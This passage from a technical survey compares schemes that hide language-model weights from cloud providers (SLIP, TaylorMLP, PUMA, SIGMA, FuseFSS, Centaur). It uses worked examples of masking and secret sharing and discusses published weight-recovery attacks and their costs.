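A model of this size may not need the masks at all. Qwen2.5-72B takes up about 73 GB in 8-bit form, and the trusted GPU, an H200, holds 141 GB, so the owner could run the whole model on it. The H200 can read 73 GB from its memory in about 15 milliseconds, well under the 43 milliseconds per token that MOSAIC already keeps it busy. The masks make more sense for a model with a trillion weights, which would need many trusted GPUs, or for an owner whose only trusted processor is much weaker than an H200.

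## SLIP and TaylorMLP: withholding or re-encoding part of the weights

MOSAIC masks every weight it hands over. An owner could instead hand over most of the weights unmasked and keep back only the most important part. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides chosen weight matrices between a trusted machine, such as the owner's server or an enclave, and an untrusted one. It was designed for customers' laptops and phones as the untrusted machines, but a provider's GPU server is in the same position.

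### Splitting a matrix by its singular values

Singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of components, each of which is a column times a row, scaled by a number called its singular value. Components with large singular values usually affect the output most. SLIP withholds the k largest components and releases the sum of the rest.

This matrix has the singular values 9 and 1, and the owner withholds the larger component:

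```
Original W:     Withheld part:      Released part:
[ 5  4 ]        [ 4.5  4.5 ]        [  0.5  -0.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]        [ 4.5  4.5 ]        [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

For the input (1, 2), the trusted machine computes (13.5, 13.5) from the withheld part, and the provider computes (−0.5, 0.5) from the released part. The sum is (13, 14), the same output that W gives.

The trusted machine saves work by storing each component as a column and a row. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and k = 50, it does about 410,000 multiplications per token, 2.4 percent of the 16.8 million that the whole matrix would require.

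Refael and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-7B depend on the largest components of their weight matrices. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components in a single layer raised the model's perplexity from about 10 to thousands. Skipping whole layers did the most damage near the start of the model and some damage near the end. They therefore suggest splitting every matrix in several of the first and last layers and withholding about 50 components from each.

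### Hiding the values that the machines exchange

A provider that saw a layer's inputs and outputs could solve for W and subtract the released part to get the withheld part. SLIP prevents this as Slalom does, with fresh input masks whose effect the trusted machine computes in advance.

In the example, doubling the released part turns its entries into 1 and −1, so the machines can compute modulo 101. With the mask (40, 73), the provider receives (41, 75) instead of (1, 2) and returns (67, 34). The trusted machine subtracts (68, 33), the product of the mask and the doubled matrix, to get (−1, 1), and halves this to (−0.5, 0.5). It adds its own result, (13.5, 13.5), applies the activation function and masks the output for the next layer. Every mask is equally likely, so the provider learns nothing about the input from (41, 75).

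*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) added a check against a provider that returns false results. The trusted machine draws a secret random vector and multiplies it by the released matrix in advance. It can then test each returned vector with two short multiplications. With a prime modulus near 2³¹ and 224 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most about one in ten million.

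### The cost of SLIP

Refael and colleagues estimated SLIP's speed by calculation. They treated LLaMA2-7B as a stack of 224 square matrices and split 70 of them between a small Nvidia device and a trusted cloud server. For an input of 32 tokens, they estimated 222 milliseconds, with 150 on the device, 71 for data transfer and less than 1 on the server. The server did 1.5 percent of the operations.

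The figures for the transfer time and the server's share are both too low. The calculation counts the 35-millisecond network delay once, but each of the 70 split matrices needs its own exchange, so the delay adds up to about 2.5 seconds. The paper's formula also gives 18.5 million numbers to transfer, ten times the total in its results. Sending them would take another 3 seconds at the assumed network speed. An enclave next to the GPU would avoid most of this delay.

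The 1.5 percent also leaves out the work of preparing fresh masks, which for the 70 split matrices amounts to 31 percent of the model's multiplications. The estimate is instead based on the server mixing each mask from 50 sampled noise vectors. If these come from a fixed stock, the security proof doesn't apply. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* presents the attack on such stocks and lists SLIP among the systems with input masks, but doesn't test the attack on SLIP.

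### What the security proof covers

Refael and colleagues prove that SLIP protects the model from a semi-honest provider if the split is "safe". A split is safe if an attacker with only query access could nearly match any model that an attacker could build from queries and the released part. The definition compares models by average loss, so if the original has a loss of 2.0, a copy within 5 percent has a loss of at most 2.1.

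The proof replaces the masked messages with random numbers and shows that the provider couldn't tell the difference. The messages therefore add nothing to what the provider can learn from the released weights and the model's answers. The proof doesn't establish that the released weights are harmless. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that such splits are safe, and Jain and colleagues assume this in their theorems.

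The definition allows both attackers any amount of time polynomial in the model's size, which is enough to train a new model on the original's answers. A released part could therefore count as safe even if it saved a thief most of the work of that training.

The proof also depends on which layers the owner splits. In the full protocol from 2024, the trusted machine sends a split layer's plain output to the provider whenever the next layer isn't split. If a split layer is between two unsplit ones, the provider sees its input and output and can solve for the weights. With several split layers in a row, the provider sees only the first layer's input and the last layer's output. This makes the weights harder to recover, but the proof doesn't cover this case. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by proving their theorems for a network in which every layer is split.

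### What the released part gives away

Refael and colleagues tested whether an attacker could repair the released part by fine-tuning Phi-2 on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. Splits that released 92 to 97.5 percent of the model resisted repair. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the speed estimate, where 50 components from each of 70 matrices make up about 0.8 percent of the weights.

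This test doesn't account for everything an attacker can learn from the released matrices. Different components have perpendicular directions, so the released components show which directions are missing. In the example, the released part lies along (1, −1), so the withheld part must lie along (1, 1), and the attacker lacks only the number 9. Refael and colleagues recognize that an attacker can recover a single withheld component, and they require withholding at least two.

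Withholding more components doesn't remove the clue, however. A released square matrix still reveals the k missing input directions and the k missing output directions, so only a k × k table of numbers is unknown. With k = 50, this is 2,500 numbers per matrix, or 175,000 for all 70 matrices in the speed estimate. An attacker would probably find it much easier to fit so few numbers to the model's answers than to repair the model with LoRA without the clue. Rounding the released weights would blur the missing directions. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on SLIP.

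With a public base model, the attacker can estimate the missing numbers without any training. Suppose the owner fine-tuned W from this matrix:

```
[ 4.9  4.1 ]
[ 4.0  5.1 ]
```

The public matrix has a strength of 9.05 along (1, 1), close to the secret 9. Adding that component to the released part gives 5.025 on the diagonal and 4.025 elsewhere. Every entry is then within 0.025 of the private weight, while the public matrix is off by up to 0.1. Liu and colleagues fill gaps in much the same way after removing ArrowCloak's low-rank mask. The attacker in SLIP's repair test had no public base model, so the test offers little reassurance to an owner who fine-tuned one.

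Such an owner could instead release only the public base and keep small private additions in the enclave, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. Releasing the base reveals nothing new, because anyone could already download it. Additions of rank 50 would require as much arithmetic in the enclave as SLIP's withheld components, and the enclave would still have to mask the values it exchanges. This method doesn't help an owner who trained a model from scratch, and it works only if small additions can hold what the owner wants the model to learn.

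### TaylorMLP: publishing a slower model

SLIP needs a trusted machine for every token. In principle, cryptographic obfuscation could turn a model into a program that hides its weights and runs without a trusted machine, but it is far too slow. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones. Obfuscating it takes 23.5 minutes and 11.6 GB of storage, and each run takes 77 seconds.

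Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, designed TaylorMLP for the more modest purpose of letting users try a model on their own private data. Users download a complete but slow version and ask the owner for the real weights if they want full speed. The download is already a working copy, so TaylorMLP can protect only the model's speed and the weights needed for fine-tuning.

It re-encodes part of the second feed-forward matrix in each layer. In the original model, a hidden unit with input z contributes w·f(z + b) to an output, where w is a weight, b is a constant called a bias and f is the activation function. A Taylor series approximates f near a chosen point from its value and derivatives there. With s = z₀ + b, the contribution is approximately

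Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² + … + Θ_N(z − z₀)ᴺ, where Θₙ = w·f⁽ⁿ⁾(s)/n!

Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of f. The owner publishes z₀ and the coefficients Θₙ but not w or b. It sets z₀ halfway between the smallest and largest inputs the unit receives on a large sample of text.

If w = 2, b = 0.4 and z₀ = 0.6, then s = 1. If f is SiLU, a common activation function equal to x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the first three coefficients are 1.462, 1.855 and 0.302. For z = 1, they give 1.462 + 1.855 × 0.4 + 0.302 × 0.16 = 2.253, while the exact value is 2.246. Using more terms would be more accurate but take longer to compute.

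TaylorMLP converted 1.31 billion of Llama-3-8B's weights. With N = 4, the converted model matched the original's average accuracy on four benchmarks but took 4.3 times as long per token. Mistral-7B needed N = 8 and took 8.7 times as long.

Wang and colleagues considered it infeasible to recover the original weights. They tested this by replacing the protected weights with random numbers and trying to retrain those weights. Fine-tuning brought Mistral-7B to an average accuracy of 7.8 percent, against 46.1 percent for the original. Distillation on 35,600 texts left Llama-3-8B with a perplexity of about 257, against 12.7 for the original. But these attacks didn't use the published coefficients, so the results don't show whether the weights can be recovered from them.

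### Defining a secure release

In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) defined security for such releases through games between an owner and an attacker. In the weight-recovery game, the owner trains a model with weights W and publishes a transformed version, W′. The attacker sees W′ and any public key, produces a guess, W\*, and wins if W\* is less than a set distance from W. A scheme is secure against weight recovery if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

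Two other games are stricter. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker wins by getting the published model's answers with less computation than the published model needs. In the indistinguishability game, the attacker receives two sets of weights trained on the same data, plus the published version of one of them, and has to tell which set it came from. An attacker who can recover the weights with little computation can also run them at full speed and recognize which set they match, so a scheme that fails the weight-recovery game also fails these two.

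Yang and colleagues acknowledge that security against weight recovery is a weak guarantee, useful mainly for showing that a scheme is broken. A permuted model could satisfy it and still work as a copy of the original. The indistinguishability standard is too strict, because an attacker can run the published model and both candidates on the same inputs and compare the answers. Any scheme that preserves the answers therefore fails, unless the two candidates behave alike or the attacker has too little computing time to run them.

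### Recovering TaylorMLP's weights

Yang and colleagues broke TaylorMLP by dividing one coefficient by another, which cancels the secret weight. In the example, Θ₀/Θ₁ = 1.462/1.855 = 0.788. This ratio equals f(s)/f′(s), and for SiLU only s = 1 gives that value. The attacker subtracts the published z₀ from s to get b = 0.4, then divides Θ₀ by f(1) = 0.731 to get w = 2. On real models, a standard numerical solver finds s.

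All the weights leaving a hidden unit share the same s, so solving for s once reveals them all. In LLaMA models, which have no bias b, s is the published z₀, and a single division gives each weight.

The attack needs no queries, training data or public base model. Yang and colleagues ran it on a 20-core computer without a GPU and counted a weight as recovered if it was within 1 percent of the original.

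| Model | Protected weights | Recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 s | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 s | $0.05 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88% | 418 s | $0.17 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.44 billion | 100.00% | 319 s | $0.13 |
| Llama2-13B | 2.83 billion | 100.00% | 571 s | $0.22 |

The few failures came from rounding errors at unusual values, where the ratio of derivatives becomes numerically unstable. No repaired version of TaylorMLP appears to have followed. A new version wouldn't protect models already released in the old format, because anyone who had downloaded one could still recover its weights.

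## PUMA: secret-sharing the weights among servers

Every scheme described so far gives one provider the weights in altered or incomplete form. Secret sharing instead divides them among several providers as random-looking shares. Their servers then compute the model's answers together without recombining the shares. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation, or MPC.

### From whom the weights are hidden

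Most MPC research on language models doesn't try to hide the weights from a hired provider. In two-party inference, which CipherGPT also uses, the owner runs one computer and the user runs the other, so the protocol hides the weights only from the user. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a system for image-recognition networks. Its weights "never leave the server", where they are kept in readable form, so if the owner rents that server, the provider can copy them from memory.

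In outsourced inference, the owner splits the weights into shares, sends each server its part and can then go offline. Users split their prompts in the same way. No server holds a readable weight, so this can hide the weights from providers.

The same protocol can serve both purposes. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) at Ant Group designed PUMA with an owner, a user and three servers that do the computing. The owner and the user can also act as two of the servers, with an outside party as the third, which gives PUMA the same layout as MPCFormer, an earlier system. In that layout the owner's machine starts out with all the weights, so the owner can't rent that machine from a provider it distrusts.

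Papers often describe both arrangements as protecting the model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and finds that 49 protect both the prompts and the model. But it defines model privacy as hiding the weights from the user, and 43 of the 62 systems involve only two parties or a client and a server.

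### Multiplying shared numbers

Servers can add shared numbers without communicating, by each adding its own shares. Multiplication is harder because if a weight and an input are each split between two servers, their product includes terms that combine a share on one server with a share on the other.

The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple made up of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Someone prepares the triple in advance and splits it between the servers. Suppose the weight is 7, the input is 5 and the triple is (12, 30, 60), since 12 × 30 = 360, which is 60 modulo 100.

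| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 64 | 43 | 7 |
| Input | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| a | 40 | 72 | 12 |
| b | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| c | 88 | 72 | 60 |
| Weight − a | 24 | 71 | 95 |
| Input − b | 80 | 95 | 75 |
| Product | 58 | 77 | 35 |

The servers send each other their shares of the two differences, so both obtain 95 and 75. Each then computes c + 95b + 75a from its own shares, and Server 1 also adds 95 × 75. Their results, 58 and 77, are shares of 35, the correct product. This works because the weight is a + 95 and the input is b + 75, and multiplying these sums gives the terms that the servers added.

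Like a single share, the revealed 95 doesn't narrow down the weight. For a whole matrix W, the servers use a random matrix A and reveal W − A. They do this only once, since the weights don't change, but every token needs a new random input mask B and the product BA. Preparing that product takes as much work as multiplying the input by W, as was also the case with the fresh input masks in Slalom.

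Many systems leave this preparation to a separate party, called a dealer. The dealer knows A and every server knows W − A, so a dealer that colludes with any one server can recover the weights. With two servers and a dealer, the owner must therefore trust three parties not to collude.

### PUMA's three servers

PUMA needs no dealer for its multiplications because it splits every number into three random pieces and gives each server two of them, a scheme cryptographers call replicated secret sharing. The weight 7 might become 20, 35 and 52, and the input 5 might become 41, 13 and 51.

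| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the weight | 20, 35 | 35, 52 | 52, 20 |
| Pieces of the input | 41, 13 | 13, 51 | 51, 41 |
| Part of the product | 15 | 16 | 4 |

Multiplying the two sums gives nine terms, and for each term, some server holds both numbers. Server 1 computes 20 × 41 + 35 × 41 + 20 × 13 = 2,515, or 15 modulo 100. The other servers compute three terms each, and the parts add up to 35 modulo 100.

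Each server now has one piece of the product, but it needs two for the next step. Before passing its piece to a neighbour, it adds a random number to hide how it computed the piece. The servers choose these numbers so that they add up to 0 modulo 100, for example 30, 25 and 45. The pieces become 45, 41 and 49, which still add up to 35 modulo 100. Each server then sends its new piece to its neighbour.

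A server can add up thousands of such products before it sends anything. For the 58.7-million-weight LLaMA-3 8B matrix from the section on random masks, each server would send only 4,096 numbers (33 KB) per token for the multiplication.

Model weights are fractions, but shares are whole numbers. PUMA therefore multiplies each value by 2¹⁸, rounds the result and computes modulo 2⁶⁴. The number 0.5 becomes 131,072 and 0.25 becomes 65,536. The product of these two whole numbers is too large by a factor of 2¹⁸, so the servers must divide by 2¹⁸ after every multiplication.

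The servers can't each divide their own shares separately. In the two-server example, dropping the last digit of 35 should give 3, but dropping the last digits of the shares, 58 and 77, gives 5 and 7, which add up to 12. The result is wrong because the original shares add up to 135, which is more than 100, and neither server can tell this from its own share. CrypTen, a widely used library from 2021, has each server divide its own shares anyway, which rarely gives a badly wrong result when the modulus is very large. *Sigma*, by Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, warns that other researchers have since shown this shortcut to be insecure. PUMA's servers use a joint protocol for the division.

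The format also takes eight times as much memory on each server as the usual 16-bit format, because each server stores two 8-byte pieces for every weight instead of 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 110 GB on each of the three servers.

### Why the small steps take most of the traffic

Activation functions, SoftMax and normalization are a small part of ordinary inference, but they account for most of the traffic in MPC because they require comparisons, exponentials and divisions. To check whether a shared number is negative, the servers must compute its top bit, which depends on carries from all the bits below it. They compute these carries with many small multiplications on shared bits, exchanging messages at each stage.

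PUMA replaces the activation function GELU with four simpler pieces. The replacement is 0 below −4, a cubic polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a sixth-degree polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and x itself above 3. For x = 1, the sixth-degree polynomial gives 0.833, and the exact value of GELU is 0.841. The servers can't reveal which piece applies, because that would leak information about x. They make three comparisons, compute both polynomials and use the secret-shared results of the comparisons to select the right value. BERT-Base has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units each, so a 128-token text requires 4.7 million GELUs and about 14 million comparisons.

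For SoftMax, the servers first find the largest score in each row and subtract it, so that every exponent is negative. They then approximate eˣ by (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings, and treat it as zero when x is below −14. For x = −1 this gives 0.362, while the exact value is 0.368. PUMA also computes one reciprocal per row and multiplies by it, which takes less work than dividing every entry. Normalization needs the reciprocal of a square root. Even looking up a token's embedding takes a lot of computation, because the servers mustn't learn which token it is. They compare the secret-shared token number with every entry in the vocabulary, which takes 32,000 tests per prompt token for LLaMA-7B.

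Dong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. PUMA sent 3.8 GB for a 32-token prompt with GPT2-Base and 1.8 GB for an 8-token prompt with LLaMA-7B. That is 118 MB per prompt token for GPT2-Base and 224 MB for LLaMA-7B, which has more than 50 times as many weights.

The approximations hardly affected accuracy. Scores changed by at most 0.011 across three BERT-type models, and perplexity changed by at most 0.02 across three GPT-2 models. Substitutes that need less computation can reduce accuracy much more. When Dong and colleagues replaced LayerNorm in BERT-Base with the simpler normalization that MPCFormer had used to estimate its resource use, the score on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 0.616 to −0.020, no better than guessing.

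### What one server learns, and what two can do

A semi-honest PUMA server sees two of the three pieces of each weight, and the missing piece could be any number. The messages the server receives during inference are also random, so it learns nothing about the values of the weights, even with unlimited computing power. This guarantee requires truly random blinding numbers. Servers usually generate them from short shared keys to reduce traffic, and the messages are then secure only against attackers with realistic computing power.

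The architecture and matrix sizes usually remain visible, but a public base model doesn't help a single server recover the weights, because the pieces it holds are statistically independent of them. Unlike with STIP, a provider that runs one PUMA server also gains little by opening a user account. As long as it follows the protocol, it gets only the answers any user gets. It can still train a surrogate model on those answers, but Dong and colleagues exclude attacks of that kind from PUMA's guarantee.

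If two servers collude, they can recover every weight exactly, up to the original rounding, without any queries or training. In the example, servers 1 and 2 hold 20, 35 and 52 between them, and adding these gives 7. One server only has to send the other the missing piece of each weight. For 7 billion weights this is 56 GB, which takes 45 seconds over a 10 Gbps connection.

The owner would probably never find out, because the two servers could copy their pieces without disturbing the protocol. They could also combine the pieces years later if both had kept old copies. The servers can limit this by regularly adding new random values that sum to zero to their pieces. An old piece from one server then can't be combined with a new piece from another to recover the weights, but pieces copied in the same period still can.

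### What makes non-collusion credible

Splitting the weights among servers does little to keep them secret if one company controls all the servers. Dong and colleagues ran PUMA on three Alibaba Cloud servers, which is reasonable for measuring speed but would give Alibaba all the shares in a real service. An owner needs at least three separately managed providers and has to check that none of them rents its machines from another.

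Companies in the same country may have to obey the same court or government, so an owner worried about this would also want the companies to be in different jurisdictions. Common software is another weakness, because all PUMA servers run a framework called SecretFlow-SPU, and a malicious update to it could copy the shares from all three companies.

Putting the servers in different jurisdictions usually adds network delay, and protocols with many rounds of messages become much slower when each round takes tens of milliseconds. Using different cloud companies doesn't have to add much delay, because competitors often have data centres in the same city.

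An alternative is to keep the servers close together and run each one in an enclave from a different chip vendor. A provider that operated all three machines would then have to break two vendors' enclaves to get the weights. This requires trusting the hardware instead of the companies. A later section examines this reliance on hardware.

An owner can also use more servers. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested inference with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, run on 11 machines. Protocols of this type can in principle keep secrets if fewer than half the parties collude, or up to 31 of 63, but packing several secrets into each share lowers that limit. The paper also found that one step of LXY24, the protocol it built on, leaked private information, and replaced that step with a slower one. Such errors can expose secrets even if no servers collude.

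The owner could also run one of the servers itself. If the weights were split between two servers and the owner prepared the triples, the provider could not recover the weights by colluding, because the owner would hold the only other share. But each server does at least as much matrix multiplication as ordinary inference requires, so the owner might as well run the model alone. Centaur, the subject of the next section, reduces this computation by letting the provider see permuted intermediate values.

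Nobody can test non-collusion the way cryptanalysts test LWE, so the owner has to judge whether the companies would lose more than they gain by colluding. Two large cloud companies with many other customers would risk a lot by stealing a small firm's fine-tuned model. A model worth billions would tempt them more, and employees or intruders could steal the shares without the companies' knowledge.

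### When a server breaks the protocol

PUMA's proof covers only servers that follow the protocol. A server that deviates can add any number to the piece it passes on after a multiplication, and the product changes by that number. The other servers can't detect the change because the pieces look random.

At the very least, the user gets wrong answers. The weights could also be at risk if the provider has a user account. The provider could add a very large vector of its choice just before the final normalization, and the scores it received as a user would then depend almost entirely on that vector and the output layer's weights. If the service returned scores and not just text, the provider could work out the output layer by repeating this with different vectors. No published attack on PUMA appears to do this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

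Some protocols add checks that let honest servers detect such changes and stop. Recent examples are Mosformer (2025), which uses three servers, and SMASH (2026). These protocols are rare because the checks add considerable overhead. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties, only 4 protect against parties that deviate from the protocol, and the assumption in the other 3 is unclear.

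### Early costs

*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that CrypTen took 881 seconds for one inference with BERT-Base on a slow network (200 Mbps bandwidth, 40 ms delay). It spent 865 of those seconds transmitting 66 GB. A single 200 Mbps connection would need 2,640 seconds to carry that much data, so the total probably includes traffic in both directions or between several machines.

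Dong and colleagues compared PUMA with MPCFormer, which is based on CrypTen, on a faster network with 5 Gbps of bandwidth and a delay of about 1 millisecond. They turned off MPCFormer's simplified functions to make the comparison fair. For BERT-Base with 128 tokens, MPCFormer took 55 seconds and 12.1 GB, while PUMA took 34 seconds and 10.8 GB.

PUMA was also the first MPC system to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B. Dong and colleagues ran the model on three servers, each with 128 processor threads and 1 TB of memory, connected at 20 Gbps with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds.

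| Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122 s | 0.9 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 365 s | 3.9 GB |

The paper's title gives a rounder figure of five minutes. The second token took another 164 seconds. At that rate, an answer of 130 tokens, or about 100 words, would take six hours.

The second token added 2.1 GB of traffic, which a 20 Gbps connection can carry in less than a second. So computation probably took most of the time on this network, and faster hardware should speed it up a lot.

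### GPUs and function secret sharing

SIGMA, published in 2024, moved the computation to GPUs and used a different method, function secret sharing, for comparisons and other nonlinear steps. In this method, a dealer splits a function into two keys and each party evaluates its own key to get a share of the function's value. Neither key alone reveals the function.

Suppose the parties want to know whether a secret x is below 50. The dealer draws a random mask, say 80, and makes keys for a function that subtracts 80 modulo 100 and then tests whether the result is below 50. If x is 35, the parties reveal only the masked value 15 (35 + 80 modulo 100). Each party evaluates its key on 15, and the two results are shares of the answer, which is yes. The parties need to exchange messages for the comparison only to reveal the masked value.

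Gupta and colleagues report that SIGMA ran Llama2-7B in 27 seconds and Llama2-13B in 44 seconds. These times exclude the time needed to deliver the keys, which the parties can use only once. According to Das and colleagues, each query needs 255 GB of keys for Llama2-7B and 419 GB for Llama2-13B. Even at 9.4 Gbps, delivering 255 GB takes 3.6 minutes, eight times as long as the inference.

SIGMA's two parties are the owner and the user, so these times don't show how long inference takes when the weights are hidden from providers. Two hired servers could run the same kind of protocol on masked weights. The owner already knows the weights, so it could act as the dealer, but it would have to stay online and supply hundreds of gigabytes of keys for every query.

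*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains why GPUs help less here than in ordinary inference. A single rounding error in a share makes the result wrong, so the GPU has to compute exactly. Each comparison also goes through 63 levels, and starting a separate GPU operation for each level wastes time. Combining the levels into one operation made the paper's small drug-discovery model 2.9 to 4.3 times faster, but its comparison keys still took up more than 10 MB per sample on each server. Processing many samples together spreads the network delay over them but doesn't reduce the bytes per sample. PUMA's 2.1 GB per token would take at least 16 seconds over a 1 Gbps connection, however fast the GPUs were.

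The newest of these GPU systems for language models is FuseFSS, which Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) presented at ICML. It handles all the nonlinear functions with the same two operations, a batch of comparisons and a table lookup, rather than using a separate protocol for each. On BERT and GPT-style models with two servers and a dealer, it ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, with 9 to 16 percent less traffic and keys 20 to 24 percent smaller. But Ma and colleagues assume the weights are public unless they state otherwise. Their method for the nonlinear steps would also work with secret-shared weights, though the matrix multiplications would then have more overhead.

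### Which results can be compared

| System | Machines | Test | Result | Hides weights from providers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen, measured in 2024 | Two parties and a dealer, 200 Mbps | BERT-Base | 881 s, 66 GB | Not if the owner's machine is rented |
| PUMA, 2023 | Three servers, 20 Gbps | LLaMA-7B, second token | 164 s, 2.1 GB | Yes, if no two servers collude |
| SIGMA, 2024 | Two parties with GPUs and a dealer | Llama2-7B, one pass | 27 s, plus 255 GB of keys | Not if the owner's machine is rented |
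| FuseFSS, 2026 | Two servers with GPUs and a dealer | BERT and GPT-style models | 1.24–1.50 times as fast as SIGMA | Not by default |

SIGMA's time in this table is a sixth of PUMA's, but the two times aren't directly comparable. SIGMA ran on GPUs and its time excludes the delivery of its keys, while PUMA ran on ordinary processors and its time includes everything. The two systems also rely on different parties.

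Das and colleagues checked how often such comparisons are valid. They required the two systems to protect the same things against the same kind of attacker, run similar models with similar accuracy, count the same costs, treat batches in the same way, use similar networks and report enough detail. Of the 1,891 possible pairs, 395 ran compatible workloads. Only 58 of those also matched in accuracy, attacker, protected data and counted costs, and only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, met every condition. Both use homomorphic encryption, and they qualified only because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Even these two papers differ on whether to count the user's own preparation time.

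Some pairs failed because details were missing, but most differed in substance. Assumptions about attackers and parties conflicted in 1,422 pairs, and the treatment of the original model conflicted in 999. The earlier speed comparison between STIP and PUMA fails for similar reasons.

Comparisons are more reliable when one team measures the systems on the same machines. In Dong and colleagues' tests, PUMA was 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as MPCFormer on BERT-type models and 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast on GPT-2 models. Ma and colleagues' comparison with SIGMA is also useful for the nonlinear steps. Multiplying such ratios from different papers to rank all the systems would again mix measurements from different teams and machines.

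Das and colleagues also found that the largest conventional model in this research grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion with PUMA and 13 billion with SIGMA, and then stopped growing. Comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 handle 7 to 8 billion. CryptoMoE reached 16.4 billion, but its model uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token. FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model.

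Das and colleagues project that PUMA would need about 27 minutes and 21 GB of traffic per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. They extrapolate from the 7-billion-parameter test in proportion to the number of weights. This seems reasonable for the time, since most of it went to computation, but it probably overestimates the traffic. PUMA's traffic only tripled from GPT2-Base to GPT2-Large, which has six times as many weights. At that rate of growth, the 70-billion-parameter model would need around 10 GB per token. Its shares would take up more than 1.1 TB of memory on each server.

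## Centaur: permuted weights with secret-shared activations

PUMA's servers exchange most of their data during activation functions, SoftMax and normalization, because they can't see the inputs or results of these steps. Centaur, which Luo and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, avoids this by showing the provider these numbers in a shuffled order. It secret-shares the activations, which are the numbers a prompt produces inside the model, between a server run by the owner and one run by the provider. The provider gets the weights in permuted form, much as in STIP, rather than as secret shares.

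### One linear and one nonlinear step

The owner picks a random permutation π for the d numbers that pass from layer to layer and another, π₂, for the hidden units of the feed-forward step. The owner then reorders the weights to match and sends them to the provider. The user splits each prompt into two shares, one for each server, and supplies the random triples that the servers need to multiply secret-shared numbers.

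Take the activations (1, 2, 3) and a feed-forward matrix with two hidden units. Let π move the third number to the front, and let π₂ swap the hidden units:

```
W₁ = [  4   1 ]        W₁′ = [ 1   0 ]
     [ -3   2 ]              [ 1   4 ]
     [  0   1 ]              [ 2  -3 ]
```

The original matrix gives (−2, 8). In Centaur, each of the two servers holds W₁′ and a share of the reordered activations, and multiplies its share by W₁′.

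| | Owner | Provider | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 41, 77, 15 | 62, 24, 87 | 3, 1, 2 |
| After multiplying by W₁′ | 48, 63 | 60, 35 | 8, 98 |

Since 98 stands for −2 modulo 100, the result is correct apart from the swap. The servers didn't have to exchange anything, because both know W₁′. If they had held only shares of the weights, they would have needed a triple and a round of messages.

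To compute the activation function, the owner sends its share, (48, 63), to the provider. The provider adds its own share and sees (8, −2). It applies the function, which for ReLU gives (8, 0), splits the result into new random shares, such as (37, 54) and (71, 46), and sends the first to the owner. Normalization and GELU work the same way. Centaur's test models use GELU instead of ReLU. Each function takes two messages, however complicated it is.

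In attention, queries and keys both depend on the prompt, so the servers have to multiply them as secret-shared numbers, using triples. The permutations cancel in this product, so the servers also multiply the scores by a secret-shared permutation matrix before the provider sees them and applies SoftMax.

### Speed and accuracy

Luo and colleagues compared Centaur with three secret-sharing systems, MPCFormer, PUMA and SecFormer. This table shows the range of Centaur's speedups over the three systems.

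| | BERT-Large | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 1.8–2.2 | 2.0–2.8 |
| SoftMax | 3.2–93.3 | 3.7–105.5 |
| GELU | 1.4–66.8 | 1.5–76.5 |
| LayerNorm | 8.6–50.1 | 9.3–29.5 |
| Whole model, 3 Gbps network | 5.1–24.2 | 5.0–26.9 |
| Whole model, 100 Mbps network | 6.3–30.4 | 5.8–28.4 |

The overall speedup ranges from 5.0 to 30.4 times. Giving the provider readable weights only about doubled the speed of the linear layers. Showing it the shuffled activations sped up the other steps much more.

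MPCFormer and SecFormer replace some functions with simpler ones, which reduces accuracy. Even after retraining, MPCFormer raised the perplexity of GPT2-Base on one test from 24.3 to 522.3, and SecFormer raised it to 130.9. Centaur and PUMA both left it unchanged, so PUMA is the fairer comparison for Centaur. Centaur computed SoftMax and GELU about a hundred times as fast as PUMA.

Centaur also generated one token with LLaMA-7B from an eight-token prompt in 3.0 seconds, using 0.39 GB of traffic. Luo and colleagues compare this with PUMA's 200 seconds and 1.79 GB. Only the traffic figures can be fairly compared, because Centaur ran on A100 GPUs and PUMA's published time comes from CPUs.

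### The provider already has a working copy

Secret-sharing the activations hides the prompt from each server but does not protect the weights. Luo and colleagues list what the provider receives in readable form, including every layer's matrices and normalization vectors, and the embedding table with its columns reordered by π.

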